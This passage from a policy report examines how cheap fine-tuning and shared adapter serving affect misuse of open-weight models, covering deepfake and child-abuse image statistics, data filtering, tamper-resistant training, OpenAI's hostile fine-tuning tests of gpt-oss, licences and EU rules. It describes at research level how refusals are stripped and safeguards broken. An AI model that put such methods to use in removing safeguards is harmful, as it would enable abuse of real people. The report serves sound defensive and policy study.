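Cheaper fine-tuning also helps defenders, and Chan and colleagues consider whether this offsets the help it gives attackers. They treat states as the main defenders. To deter attacks, a state has to identify and punish those responsible. Chan and colleagues think that states mostly struggle to identify culprits because they lack sensors in the right places, which fine-tuning can't supply. States could also already afford any model they needed before fine-tuning got cheaper. When they fail to punish a known culprit, it is usually because the culprit is in another country. Cheaper fine-tuning therefore lowers attackers' costs without doing much to help defenders raise them again.

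This reasoning suits chemical weapons, where the defender is rich. It suits fraud, harassment and sexual images less well, because the people trying to stop those include charities, schools and small websites that are sensitive to the price of a model. Chan and colleagues allow for an exception in cybersecurity, where cheaper models could help people find and fix software flaws, so total damage might fall even if attacks increase.

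Their other argument is that sharing costs should produce more models capable enough to need testing for dangerous abilities. Groups can pool their computers to train one model over the internet, or merge fine-tunes that different people paid for, as the Swahili speakers did with the medical model. The increase does no harm if testers can keep up, but Chan and colleagues doubt that they can. The tests may require specialists to work for a long time, and it is hard to make a loose and possibly anonymous group of developers pay for them.

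How much testing this requires depends on the threshold. Checking whether a model refuses a standard list of dangerous requests costs well under a dollar in computing, so a host could do that for every variant. Testing whether a model gives expert help with a weapon costs far more, and cheap storage doesn't reduce that cost. But many fine-tunes probably add little to what their base model can already do. If a regulator required the expensive tests only for models with new abilities, the number of tests might be manageable.

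Chan and colleagues left several steps in their argument unproved, and they acknowledge some of these gaps. They don't know whether attackers can get the data they would need, or whether attack or defence gains more as models improve. They also don't estimate how many groups are close to acting. If nearly all are far from it, even a large fall in cost would lead very few of them to act. They wrote that the hazards had not yet materialised and asked for research into when they might.

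### When a rarely used variant becomes worth hosting

The same reasoning applies to serving, with a business in place of the armed group. Suppose a company sells access to fine-tunes and keeps $1 from every million tokens after paying all costs except the GPU. If a variant has its own GPU, which costs $1,440 a month, it has to produce 1,440 million tokens a month to pay for itself. If 100 variants share the GPU, each has to cover only $14.40, which takes 14.4 million tokens a month.

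The table converts these amounts into numbers of users, assuming 500 tokens per reply and 50 replies a day for a regular user.

| Variants on one GPU | Tokens each must sell per month | Regular users each needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,440 million | 1,920 |
| 4 full copies | 360 million | 480 |
| 16 copies at 4 bits | 90 million | 120 |
| 100 adapters | 14.4 million | 19 |
| 1,000 adapters | 1.44 million | 2 |

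In every row, the company still has to sell 1,440 million tokens a month to cover the GPU's cost. That is a constant rate of about 556 tokens a second, more than half of what one GPU produced in the 2023 *Punica* tests. A company with no customers loses money however many variants it offers. But when variants share a GPU, no particular variant needs an audience. Once sales from the popular variants cover the GPU's cost, the company can add a variant that two people want without working out whether it will pay for itself.

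Sharing lowers the threshold only about sixfold compared with a careful operator's 16 compressed copies. The $1 margin is also generous, since Fireworks AI charges $0.20 per million tokens for a small model. A company that kept all of that would need five times as many users in every row.

Hardware is also getting cheaper, so sharing partly brings forward savings that would have come anyway. In the earlier comparison, sharing was 7 to 25 times cheaper than a careful operator's setup. If serving costs halved every nine months, the rate Chan and colleagues used for training, hardware alone would take two to three and a half years to match that saving. Nobody knows whether serving costs will fall at that rate, so this is only a rough estimate of how much sooner sharing lowers them.

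### Which actors gain

A person who runs one safety-stripped model at home gains almost nothing from multi-adapter serving, because they already own the computer and have no other models to share its memory. The same is true of the chemical attackers Chan and colleagues describe, who need one capable model that nobody else can see. Cheaper serving therefore adds little to the gravest danger in their argument, where cheaper fine-tuning is what matters.

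The gain is largest for services that need many variants with few users each, such as a role-play site with hundreds of characters or a political campaign that wants a different writer for each audience. But both could instead load one model and describe the character or audience in each request, which costs almost nothing. Adapters are worth the trouble only where descriptions fail, for example if a character has to keep up an unusual style over long conversations. Most documented cases involve sexual content, so it is still a guess that political campaigns would use an adapter for each audience.

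An image generator can't draw a private person from a written description because it has never learned what that person looks like. The established workaround is to make an adapter for each person, so the number of variants grows with the number of people depicted. Each variant may interest only a handful of users.

| Actor | Variants needed | Could written instructions replace them? | Gain from shared serving |
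|---|---|---|---|
| Person running a model at home | one or a few | sometimes | almost none |
| Small group planning an attack | one | no | almost none |
| Role-play service | up to hundreds | often | moderate to large |
| Campaign aimed at many audiences | dozens or hundreds | often | moderate to large |
| Site offering images of real people | one for each person | rarely | large |
| Company hosting other people's fine-tunes | hundreds or thousands | no | large |

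### Adapters that depict real people

Image adapters are the best-documented case of cheap variants causing harm. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) studied models made to produce deepfakes, which are realistic synthetic images of identifiable people. They searched the largest hub for image models and found 34,439 variants that uploaders had tagged as depicting celebrities. These variants had been downloaded 14.9 million times in total, and 80% were tagged as adapters. The first appeared in November 2022, and users uploaded almost 2,400 in December 2024, the last month of the data.

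Hawkins and colleagues also hand-labelled 15,349 variants of two popular families of base models on two hubs. About 2,080 were made to depict real people, and 96% of those people were women. On the image hub, models of women received 98% of the downloads. Many uploaders hinted at sexual use. Of the 34,439 celebrity models, 14.5% carried the tag "sexy", although explicit terms were rare, perhaps because the hub's rules forbade sexual images of real people. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not generate any images, so they inferred the models' purposes from names, tags and descriptions.

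Some of the people depicted were not widely known. More than 1,100 models had a tag referring to Instagram, and one depicted a person with fewer than 10,000 followers there.

The 100 most popular models had about 1.43 million downloads, a little under 10% of the total, and the other 34,339 averaged around 390 each. A business that gave each model its own GPU would have served only the famous faces and missed most of the demand. People who want a rarely used variant can download it and run it at home, so these figures show demand that cheap hosting could meet, but don't show that cheap hosting created it.

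Production is more concentrated. The 34,439 models came from 2,804 accounts, and one account made 975 of them. Half of the accounts uploaded only one model. Tips for all the celebrity models came to only about $1,500, so most uploaders can't have been working for money earned through the hub.

The hub also had a section where users could pay others to make things for them. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, collected 4,847 of these requests from the section's first 14 months, through January 2025. Most of them (2,984) asked for adapters, which buyers could reuse, and about half as many asked for finished images. The average payment was $6.00 for adult material and $5.30 for everything else, not counting private payments. Six dollars rents a GPU for three hours at the $2 hourly rate used earlier.

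Ghosh and colleagues identified 323 requests for real people, 289 of them for women. They classed only 24 as sexually explicit. The hub had banned requests for real people in August 2024, but some appeared afterwards. Both studies' data end before the hub's wider ban of May 2025, so they describe the market when the hub mostly tolerated such models. The hub attributed that ban partly to new regulations in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media.

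### Storing and running a catalogue of people

*Delta-SVD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows how compression can reduce the storage needed to host many personalised image models, though its main test subjects were harmless, such as a particular backpack or toy bear. The researchers fully fine-tuned an image generator on each of 30 subjects, then kept only a compressed version of the changes to the base model. This reduced the storage for each model from 4,994 MiB (a mebibyte, or MiB, is slightly more than a megabyte) to 151 MiB, while keeping 98% of the original's score for likeness to the subject. At these sizes, 1,000 models would take up 0.14 tebibytes (TiB) instead of 4.8.

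Compression makes the catalogue much smaller but saves little money. At Hugging Face's retail price, storing the full catalogue would cost about $63 a month, compared with about $2 for the compressed one. Anyone who could afford the GPUs to run such a service could already afford to store the full catalogue.

The smaller files matter more for speed. A server with the base model already in memory took 8.4 seconds to load a full personalised model from disk and 0.4 seconds to load and apply the compressed changes. Drawing an image took about 2.3 seconds. If every request is for a different subject, a server with full copies spends most of its time loading, and a server with compressed changes handles about four times as many requests. The advantage shrinks if the server has recently read the files, because they then load in less than a second either way. Zhang, Chen and colleagues measured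 likeness with an automatic score and think stronger compression needs testing with human judges.

Some variants seem to be used very little. *Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 24 days of data from Alibaba's commercial image generator in late 2024. Customers used 874 adapters. The 44 most popular accounted for 53.5% of all uses, and the median adapter was used five times. A request with one adapter took 39 seconds on average, so the median adapter kept a GPU busy for a little over three minutes in the whole period, too little for any operator to give it a GPU of its own.

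Requests with one adapter also took 66% longer than those with none, though other differences between them may have contributed. The adapters in the data had anonymous labels, so nobody can tell whether any depicted real people.

One case directly links hosted generation to abuse. The image-model hub let users generate images on its own site, and a hosting company ran the models for it on rented cloud servers. An investigation by 404 Media found that executives of the hosting company had said it was producing images for the hub that "could be categorized as child pornography". Reporters also saw prompts from users trying to make such images, and sexual images of real people. Both companies then introduced new controls. Users of the site did not need a powerful computer or technical skill, so hosting widened access to these models. The case does not show whether the low cost of sharing GPUs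 made the service possible.

### Child sexual abuse imagery

Modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for producing AI-generated sexual images of children, according to Bengio and colleagues. The best counts come from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and works to remove such material. Its report *Harm without limits* (2026) says that IWF analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos from 2025 as realistic depictions of child sexual abuse. Girls made up 97% of the children in the illegal AI-generated images. On a single dark-web forum in December 2025, the analysts found 202 models made to produce such material, some of them depicting children whom the authorities had already identified as victims of abuse.

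The IWF blames adapters for much of the growth. It argues that they have made customised models cheap enough for ordinary users, and that the files are small, easy to share and usable offline. This supports Chan and colleagues' claim about the cost of making variants. It offers less support for a claim about serving, because people who run these files on their own machines gain nothing from a shared GPU.

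The yearly figures don't follow the price of adapters closely either. The 2025 total was 14% higher than the year before, and videos rose from 13 to 3,443, according to IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). If the IWF counted both years in the same way, still images must have fallen by about a third, from roughly 7,000 to under 4,600, although image adapters had not become any harder to make. All the growth was in video, where the base models had improved a great deal.

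The counts depend on what analysts find and what the public reports, so they are a poor guide to how much material exists. Another of the charity's measures, the number of reports containing realistic AI-generated material, grew much faster, from 193 in 2024 to 491 in 2025, according to IWF's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). Some of the material appeared on AI companion sites, where users talk to invented characters. Such sites could benefit from cheap variants, but the IWF does not report how they run their models.

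### Other explanations for the growth

Better base models explain at least part of the rise in deepfakes. Hawkins and colleagues found a sharp increase in new celebrity models in August 2024, when a company released a much better open-weight image generator. Serving costs did not change as abruptly that month. In the study's hand-labelled sample, 29% of the new generator's variants depicted real people, compared with 7.3% of the older family's.

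Hawkins and colleagues nevertheless think that efficient fine-tuning was the main driver, because 80% of the celebrity models were adapters. That figure shows which method people preferred, but not how many would have made no model at all if the method had been more expensive. The new generator also made better pictures and was easier to adapt, so we can't use its release to separate the two causes.

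The choices of a few developers may matter more than cheaper storage or serving. According to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025), the earlier wave of sexual deepfakes came mainly from a small number of image models whose developers trained them on web data that included pornography, published the weights, and added too few safeguards. The same pattern was emerging in 2025 with a few open-weight video models. If that is right, a cheap adapter is dangerous mostly when its base model can already produce sexual images.

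Much of the abuse involves no adapters. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) maps 11 kinds of technology that contribute to sexual deepfakes, including search engines, app stores, advertising platforms and payment processors as well as models. An app that produced fake nude images had more than 95,000 active users in 2019, before the current image generators existed. Its successors need only one photograph of the victim and use the same model for every victim. In December 2025, users of a large social network got its built-in chatbot, which runs on a closed model, to produce thousands of sexualised images of women and girls.

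These apps weaken the case that shared serving increases misuse, even for images of real people, where that case looked strongest. If one general model can produce such images from a photograph, an operator doesn't need to store and load an adapter for each victim. The IWF also reports that single applications now do what used to take several tools and some technical skill. Adapters may still give a closer likeness or more control, and the paid requests that Ghosh and colleagues collected show that some people wanted them. But the cost of hosting many variants would then limit only that part of the market.

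Easier installation, rather than cheaper serving, may explain any rise in misuse of text models. 10a Labs found that applications built on models stripped of their safeguards multiplied after installation became easy. Most of those models run on users' own computers, where multi-adapter serving has no effect.

### What cheap variants do for defenders

Like the operator of a role-play site, anyone who moderates content in many languages has many model variants that each see little use. A small charity could keep a separate fine-tune for recognising threats in each of 50 languages on one GPU. A school or local news site could rent a filter trained on the abuse its own users report. Few of these would exist if each needed dedicated serving at $1,440 a month.

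An abusive service with hundreds of seldom-used variants saves a lot by sharing a base model, whereas a large platform that filters messages saves little. A defender usually has to run its filter on every message, including the harmless ones, so a large platform's filters are busy all day. Small defenders gain as much as small attackers do, but the largest defenders, which protect the most people, gain the least.

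Cheap variants also help some defenders, who can build harmful fine-tunes for testing. A team needs many different models stripped of their safeguards to check whether its filter catches their output, and running them all on one GPU costs no more than running one.

### The missing evidence on serving cost

No one seems to have isolated the effect of serving prices on misuse. Hawkins and colleagues counted downloads, Ghosh and colleagues counted requests, and the IWF counted images. Base models, installers, training methods and serving all improved in the same years, so any of them could account for part of what these studies found.

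There is reason to expect some increase in misuse, because companies that host many fine-tunes can now afford to keep unpopular ones running, and some of those will be harmful. The size of the increase depends on how often hosting costs previously stopped people. They never stopped hobbyists with adequate computers, but they may have stopped businesses selling images of thousands of different people, unless those businesses could use a single general model instead.

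Researchers could test whether cheaper serving leads to more misuse by studying a host that introduced shared serving on a known date. They could compare the variants running on it before and after that date with those on a similar host that kept charging for dedicated GPUs, and check what share of the new ones had lost their safeguards or depicted real people. A hub that runs some base models on its own site and offers others only for download would allow a similar comparison, since only the hosted ones benefit from cheap serving. Either study would need records of which variants people use and what those variants do, but companies have removed the adapters' identities from the records they have released so far.

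## What original developers can do before release

An original developer has to decide what to publish before anyone has evidence from the model's use, and it cannot reverse the decision. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to one of its closed models after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it published that August. That model had more than 3 million downloads a month when *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compared the two cases.

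Casper and colleagues discuss safeguards that still matter once strangers have the weights. These exclude separate programs that check requests and answers, because anyone who runs the model can leave them out. They concede that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can only hope to make harmful fine-tuning too expensive or troublesome for most people.

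### Filtering the training data

A model trained to refuse questions about dangerous viruses retains whatever it learned about them. If the developer removes material on these viruses from the data before training, someone who modifies the model can uncover much less and has to teach it the subject.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. They first removed documents related to biological threats from the training data of some models. The strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of technical vocabulary, about 8% of the main training documents. A less strict version used a small classifier to recheck some of the flagged documents. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing as training the model.

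The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general tests but much worse on questions about biological threats, which tested fairly harmless knowledge as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the removed subjects, over 10,000 training steps. The filtered models resisted relearning throughout, more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopaedia text did not restore the knowledge either, though it quickly eroded the safeguards added after training. A group like the hospital would therefore probably not undo the filtering by accident.

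Filtering has two gaps. The filtered models could still answer a question about biological threats if the prompt included a passage with the answer, so a search tool could supply some of what the training left out. Filtering also seems to work for knowledge but not for attitudes. O'Brien and colleagues found that models another team had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text were no more consistently resistant to fine-tuning than unfiltered ones. Models don't need rare facts to produce insults or prejudice, so filtering probably does little to prevent biased derivatives.

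OpenAI got a less encouraging result for biology with gpt-oss, for which it filtered out hazardous material and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared gpt-oss with a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability that had not had the same cut. With refusals removed, the two models did about equally well on biology. This doesn't contradict the finding that near-complete removal works, because half a dataset still leaves a lot to learn from. But it shows that a developer can truthfully report filtering its data and still release a model that does well on biology. Casper and colleagues point out that model documentation often omits how much data the developer removed, which makes such claims hard to compare.

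Newer methods filter training data more precisely. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, handled medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing. When they removed whole documents, the equivalent fraction was about 1/30. Both methods worked better as the models got bigger.

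*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filtered medical documents out of the training data and also used some of them as negative examples. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the program took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. A model with about 1 billion weights then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical fine-tuning to match an unfiltered model's predictions, about 20 times the 0.10 million needed after filtering alone. However, 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the text the model was trained on.

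Computing is the cheap part of an attack on a filtered model. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one of the 305-million-token runs against the *Deep Ignorance* models would cost about $50 in rented GPUs. The team also trained its own models on protein sequences, excluding those of viruses, and then restored the lost abilities by fine-tuning. The fine-tuning cost at most about $80, even for the largest model, which has 3 billion weights.

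The training data may be the larger expense for someone trying to restore what filtering removed. O'Brien and colleagues cite a cost of more than $200,000 for the documents and test questions they used, and think truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble. The data is much easier to get for protein models, because the missing sequences are in a public database. The protection from filtering therefore depends on how hard the removed material is to find again.

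### Training a model to resist tampering

A developer can also try to make refusals persist through further training. *Tamper-resistant* training usually does this by simulating an attack and teaching the model to stay safe despite it. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes PATCHER, a method with some of the best results so far.

PATCHER makes a copy of the model, fine-tunes it on harmful examples and takes the delta, δ, between the two. The program then trains the original model, with weights θ, to minimize

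½ L(θ + δ) + ½ L(θ),

where L measures how poorly the model predicts a set of safe answers. The second term keeps the published model safe. The first asks for weights that would still give safe answers after somebody added the attack's delta to them. Simulating a new attack for every training step would be far too slow, so PATCHER reuses each delta for 1,000 steps, then makes a new one. The whole process takes 1.6 to 2.3 times as long as ordinary safety training.

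The table shows how often a model with 1.5 billion weights gave harmful answers after a real attack, averaged over three sets of test questions.

| Harmful examples used in the attack | Ordinary safety training | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|
| Same collection as in the defence's training | 51% | 21% |
| A second collection | 56% | 35% |
| A third collection | 57% | 48% |

PATCHER's protection shrinks when the attacker's examples differ from the ones the defender planned for, and an attacker can choose any examples. It also weakened as the attacker used more examples. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), an independent test of 21 open-weight models, five of them with earlier published defences, found a way to make every model comply with harmful requests while keeping most of its abilities. It did not include PATCHER.

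Mark Russinovich of Microsoft assumes that someone will strip a released model's refusals. His method, described in *Fool's Gold* (2026), trains a model to behave normally as published but to give fluent, wrong answers to hazardous requests once its refusals are gone. Seven of the eight models tested met the study's criteria. In those seven, between 51% and 90% of the answers to hazardous requests contained a flaw judged fatal to the procedure, 27 to 84 percentage points more than in stripped models without the defence. A user who can't tell which answers are correct would be unwise to act on any of them.

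The defence fails if an undefended version of the same model is already public, it doesn't cover attackers who have correct information of their own, and persistent users could still get correct procedures out of some models. It also puts hidden behaviour into a model that other people will build on. A company that strips refusals for a harmless reason could receive confident wrong answers with no sign that they are wrong. Russinovich writes that safe use would need closer control over the wrong answers than the study achieved.

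### One successful derivative serves everyone

A defence has to hold against everyone who tries to break it, because once one person succeeds and publishes the result, others can download it. Suppose each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success. 10a Labs found at least 1,055 accounts that had published safety-stripped models. If each account made one independent attempt, the probability of at least one success would be 1 − 0.999^1,055, or about 65%. If the chance were one in a hundred, at least one would almost certainly succeed.

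Real attempts aren't independent, because many producers use the same automated program. A defence that stops the program stops everyone who relies on it, and the outcome then depends on whether a few unusually able people succeed and choose to publish.

If attackers share a derivative whose safeguards they have broken, other people can use it without paying the full cost of the attack. A $200,000 dataset works out at $200 each for a thousand users, and most producers give their models away. People who want further harmful variants can start from the broken derivative instead of the defended base model, so the defence adds nothing to the cost of those variants. Cheap storage and shared serving reduce the cost of offering many adapters on top of that derivative, but they don't make the safeguards any easier to break.

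Making a safeguard expensive to undo still delays the first success after release. The expense is also a better defence when few people want the missing ability. Many hobbyists want a chat model that doesn't refuse requests, but hardly any have a reason to assemble an expensive collection of texts on dangerous biology, and a group that did so for an attack would have good reason not to share the result. Filtering such texts out of the training data may therefore work better than refusal training when many people are modifying a model, even if one determined expert could defeat either defence.

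### Testing the model after hostile modification

If someone is likely to succeed in modifying a model for harmful use, its developer needs to know how dangerous the modified model would be. Tests of the published version can't show this. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) likewise states that rigorous testing of an open-weight release should cover the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify it.

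Before publishing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI modified a nearly finished copy as an attacker might. One version answered almost every unsafe request and was otherwise about as capable as before. Others were trained further to be as good as possible at biology or hacking. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with expert staff and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch.

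OpenAI compared the biology version with o3, a closed model it had already judged to be below its "High" risk level. A model reaches that level in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The biology version beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and did worse on the rest. On most tests it was at most slightly better than the best open-weight rivals. OpenAI concluded that publishing the original model would add little to the danger, and released it.

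Comparing a model with its rivals is a reasonable way to judge a single release, since withholding the model does little good if people can already download an equivalent. The comparison is a weaker guide when every developer uses it. One company can release a model because it is only slightly better than the best one already freely available, a second can then do the same, and freely available models keep getting more capable without any release counting as a large step. A fixed capability limit would prevent this, provided outsiders could check it.

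OpenAI has not published its limit. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the tests before the release and made 17 recommendations. Six were urgent, and METR considers five of those carried out. The sixth was for clear criteria for the High level. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but did not show them to METR. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement and could only recommend changes that OpenAI could carry out within 14 working days.

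The review also left out modifiers with more resources than OpenAI's imagined attacker, because METR was not asked to consider them. A biology start-up, for example, might retrain the model heavily for honest reasons and publish the result. An attacker could then build on that derivative, which the original developer's tests would not have covered.

Despite these gaps, OpenAI did more than other developers. When Casper and colleagues wrote, gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model they knew of whose developer had reported tests after hostile fine-tuning. They add that people who design defences tend to report far greater resistance than outside teams later find, which is a reason to let outsiders do some of the testing.

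### Releasing in stages

No test team will think of everything that thousands of modifiers will try. A developer can let a limited group use the model first and watch what they do with it while there is still time to change the safeguards or cancel the release.

Developers can offer fine-tuning as a hosted service while keeping the weights private. Casper and colleagues observe that a developer using such a service as a trial would normally not restrict the training data, because the aim is to see realistic misuse before releasing the weights.

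Developers can also use a split deployment, in which some layers run on the user's computer and the rest on the developer's server, so nobody else holds a complete copy. This slows the model down because each token requires traffic between the two, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing layers if they are a small part of the whole. Developers could also tie a model to particular secure chips. Another option is to publish it in encrypted form, but current encryption systems handle only models with tens of millions of weights, about a hundredth the size of those that people commonly fine-tune.

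A trial period is best at revealing accidental problems, such as medical fine-tuning that weakens refusals. People who plan to cause harm can behave well during the trial or wait for the weights. The delay also hurts users who need the full model from the start, such as hospitals with confidential records.

### Licence terms

A licence can restrict the people who modify a model, but it does not change the weights. The most permissive licences, such as Apache 2.0 and MIT, let anyone modify a model for any purpose as long as they keep certain notices. Someone can therefore remove a model's refusals and publish the result without breaking the licence, provided the notices stay intact. Alibaba mostly uses Apache 2.0 for its open-weight models, which are often modified. The company also has a usage policy, but its model pages do not mention it, according to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient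 for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026).

Developers can set conditions on use through a model's licence. Google's licence for its Gemma models bans a list of uses, including pornography, and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the agreement, according to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025). Meta's 2024 use policy for Llama 3.2 goes further and forbids intentionally removing the model's safety measures. *Economies of Open Intelligence* found that licences allowing any use were losing share of downloads on Hugging Face, mainly to licences with acceptable-use policies.

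Modifiers often fail to pass these terms on. *AI Supply Chain Galaxy* (2026) examined 908,449 models with a recorded parent or descendant and found a compliance risk or conflicting licence label in 55% of them. About half of the models made directly from the Gemma family had lost their licence information. Other derivatives carried the wrong licence, such as Apache 2.0 on a model built from Llama 3. Most of the problems came from careless labelling, so many of these modifiers may not have meant to avoid the terms.

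More licence terms are lost when developers build applications. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025) traced models into code projects and found that projects kept the type of licence that restricts use in only 0.4% of cases. Some of these omissions are probably innocent, because a project's label may cover only its own code and not the model it calls. But someone who reads the label would not learn that any restrictions exist. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) found that in 91,067 of 232,270 chains running from a dataset through a model to an application, a later step displayed a definite licence even though the licence at an earlier step was unknown.

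These studies compare labels and don't show how people used the models. The original terms still apply when a label is missing, but they are hard to enforce because a user can plausibly claim not to have known about them. A correct label also doesn't stop anyone willing to ignore it, and many of the uncensored services ignored bans on commercial use.

Restrictive licence terms give others, such as hosting platforms, a reason to act. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes how Hugging Face took down a fine-tuned model that imitated the singing voice of China's leader, Xi Jinping. Its staff cited a custom condition in the licence of a component used to make the model, saying that people were using the model for political purposes. The case also shows that such terms can be used to remove satire.

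A license term against removing safeguards mostly affects companies, because they have lawyers and something to lose. A developer would need more than a label to deter anonymous accounts, and *Don't Trust the Label* recommends contracts or gated access, where people must accept conditions before they can download a model. But gating controls only the first download, and anyone who gets access can upload a derivative elsewhere without a gate.

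## Legal duties for people who modify models

Legislation can impose duties on people who modify models, whatever the licence says, but their capacity to comply varies widely. A bank's lawyers could complete in a week paperwork that a volunteer would never attempt.

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) compares three ways for governments to address the risks of modified models. They could regulate modifiers, make original developers limit the risks of modification, or pass no new rules and rely on ordinary liability law and voluntary guidance. The researchers, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, assume that governments will regulate the developers of powerful models in any case, and worry that a modifier could then undo the safeguards the law had required.

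### Whom to regulate

If modifiers had legal duties of their own, a regulator could act against someone who removed a model's safeguards without waiting for the original developer. Honest modifiers would also know what the law required of them. A light version of these duties could be registering with an authority and adding a page to the base model's documentation. A heavy version could require a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Williams and colleagues point out that even registration would give regulators a better idea of who modifies models.

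The main difficulty is that so many people modify models. Compliance costs are hardest on small firms, so some would stop modifying models and others would break the rules and hope not to be caught. If thousands of modifiers had to write safety cases, there might not be enough experts to write them or enough officials to read them. Modifiers also know little about how the base model was trained, and they can weaken its refusals without noticing. People who have the weights can test for this more easily than customers who fine-tune a closed model through a company's servers.

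Other industries regulate people who modify a product. In the United States and the EU, a company that wants to alter a certified aircraft needs a supplemental certificate and must test how the change affects the whole aircraft. Minor changes face lighter requirements. Food businesses in the EU must be able to name the supplier of each product and the business they sold it to. Williams and colleagues think AI regulation could borrow from both. But aircraft modifiers are few and easy to find, while anyone can copy and change a model at home. A tracing rule for models would also start from poor records, since only about a quarter of Hugging Face's repositories name a base model.

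Regulating original developers involves far fewer organisations than regulating modifiers, and most of them can afford to comply. A law could require them to test what happens when someone modifies the model, leave a safety margin for likely improvements, and tell modifiers which changes are dangerous. It could also require them to vet modifiers, monitor fine-tuning and cut off anyone who abuses it. Several large developers already do some of this.

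A developer can vet users, monitor them and cut off their access only while it controls the model. Williams and colleagues concede that many of these duties would be impractical for open-weight models. The remaining duties mostly apply before release, such as the hostile fine-tuning that OpenAI tried on gpt-oss. No developer can foresee every modification, and a developer liable for strangers' changes may decide not to publish weights. The regulator would still have no direct power over a harmful modifier, so a company could have a subsidiary do the fine-tuning that the law forbids the parent to do.

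Tort law, which lets people sue for harm caused by carelessness, already applies to modifiers in principle. It doesn't require a list of dangerous changes in advance, and careful modifiers pay nothing unless something goes wrong. But the victim has to prove that someone was careless and that the carelessness caused the harm, usually without access to the model or its records. Courts also develop doctrine slowly. And a victim can't sue a publisher nobody can identify, a serious weakness because many people who publish models with their safeguards removed are anonymous.

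Legislators could make such claims easier, for example by presuming that the modifier was responsible. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive may make them somewhat easier. According to Hacker and Holweg's *The regulation of fine-tuning*, a company that substantially modifies a general-purpose model becomes its "manufacturer" under the directive and may have to pay for damage that defects cause. That would matter to a business with assets and customers in Europe.

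Voluntary guidance is quick to issue and easy to revise. It could advise modifiers to choose properly documented base models, record their changes, report incidents, and check a model again if they suspect they have made it riskier. A court might use the guidance to judge whether a modifier took reasonable care. But only people who already want to be careful are likely to follow it.

Williams and colleagues recommend that governments issue guidance now and that any law on original developers require them to account for modification. Meanwhile, regulators should watch for harm from modified models and add narrow duties for some modifiers if the other measures prove insufficient.

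They based this caution partly on a lack of cases, writing in early 2025 that verifiable examples of modifiers causing concrete harm were "surprisingly scarce". Given what researchers have since found about image adapters, that description no longer fits sexual images of real people and of children, though it still fits weapons and large cyberattacks. The case for acting against modifiers is therefore much stronger for some harms than for others, and a single rule for everyone who fine-tunes a model would not reflect that.

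### The EU's one-third rule

The EU's AI Act puts most of its duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", roughly the organisation that develops a model and puts it on the European market under its own name. The Act does not settle who is responsible after somebody else changes the model, as the law firm Orrick explains in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025). The European Commission answers this question in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025).

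Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The European Commission's (2025) indicative test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing used to train the original model.

Computing is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single addition or multiplication. A modifier may not know the original total and may be unable to estimate it. In that case a fixed limit applies:

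- For a model with systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 is among the most capable.
- For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10^23 FLOP, the level above which the Commission generally treats a model that generates text, images or video as general-purpose.

The guidelines also contain a formula for estimating the computing used to train many language models:

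C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in training. Suppose the hospital's base model, with 8 billion weights, was trained on 15 trillion tokens. That took about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. The engineers fine-tune it on 10 million tokens, which takes 4.8 × 10^17. Since P is the same in both runs, it cancels out, and the ratio is simply 10 million to 15 trillion, or one part in 1.5 million.

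| Limit for this model | FLOP | Tokens of training | Fine-tunes of 10 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third of the original computing | 2.4 × 10^23 | 5 trillion | 500,000 |
| Fixed limit if the original figure is unknown | 3.3 × 10^22 | about 690 billion | about 69,000 |
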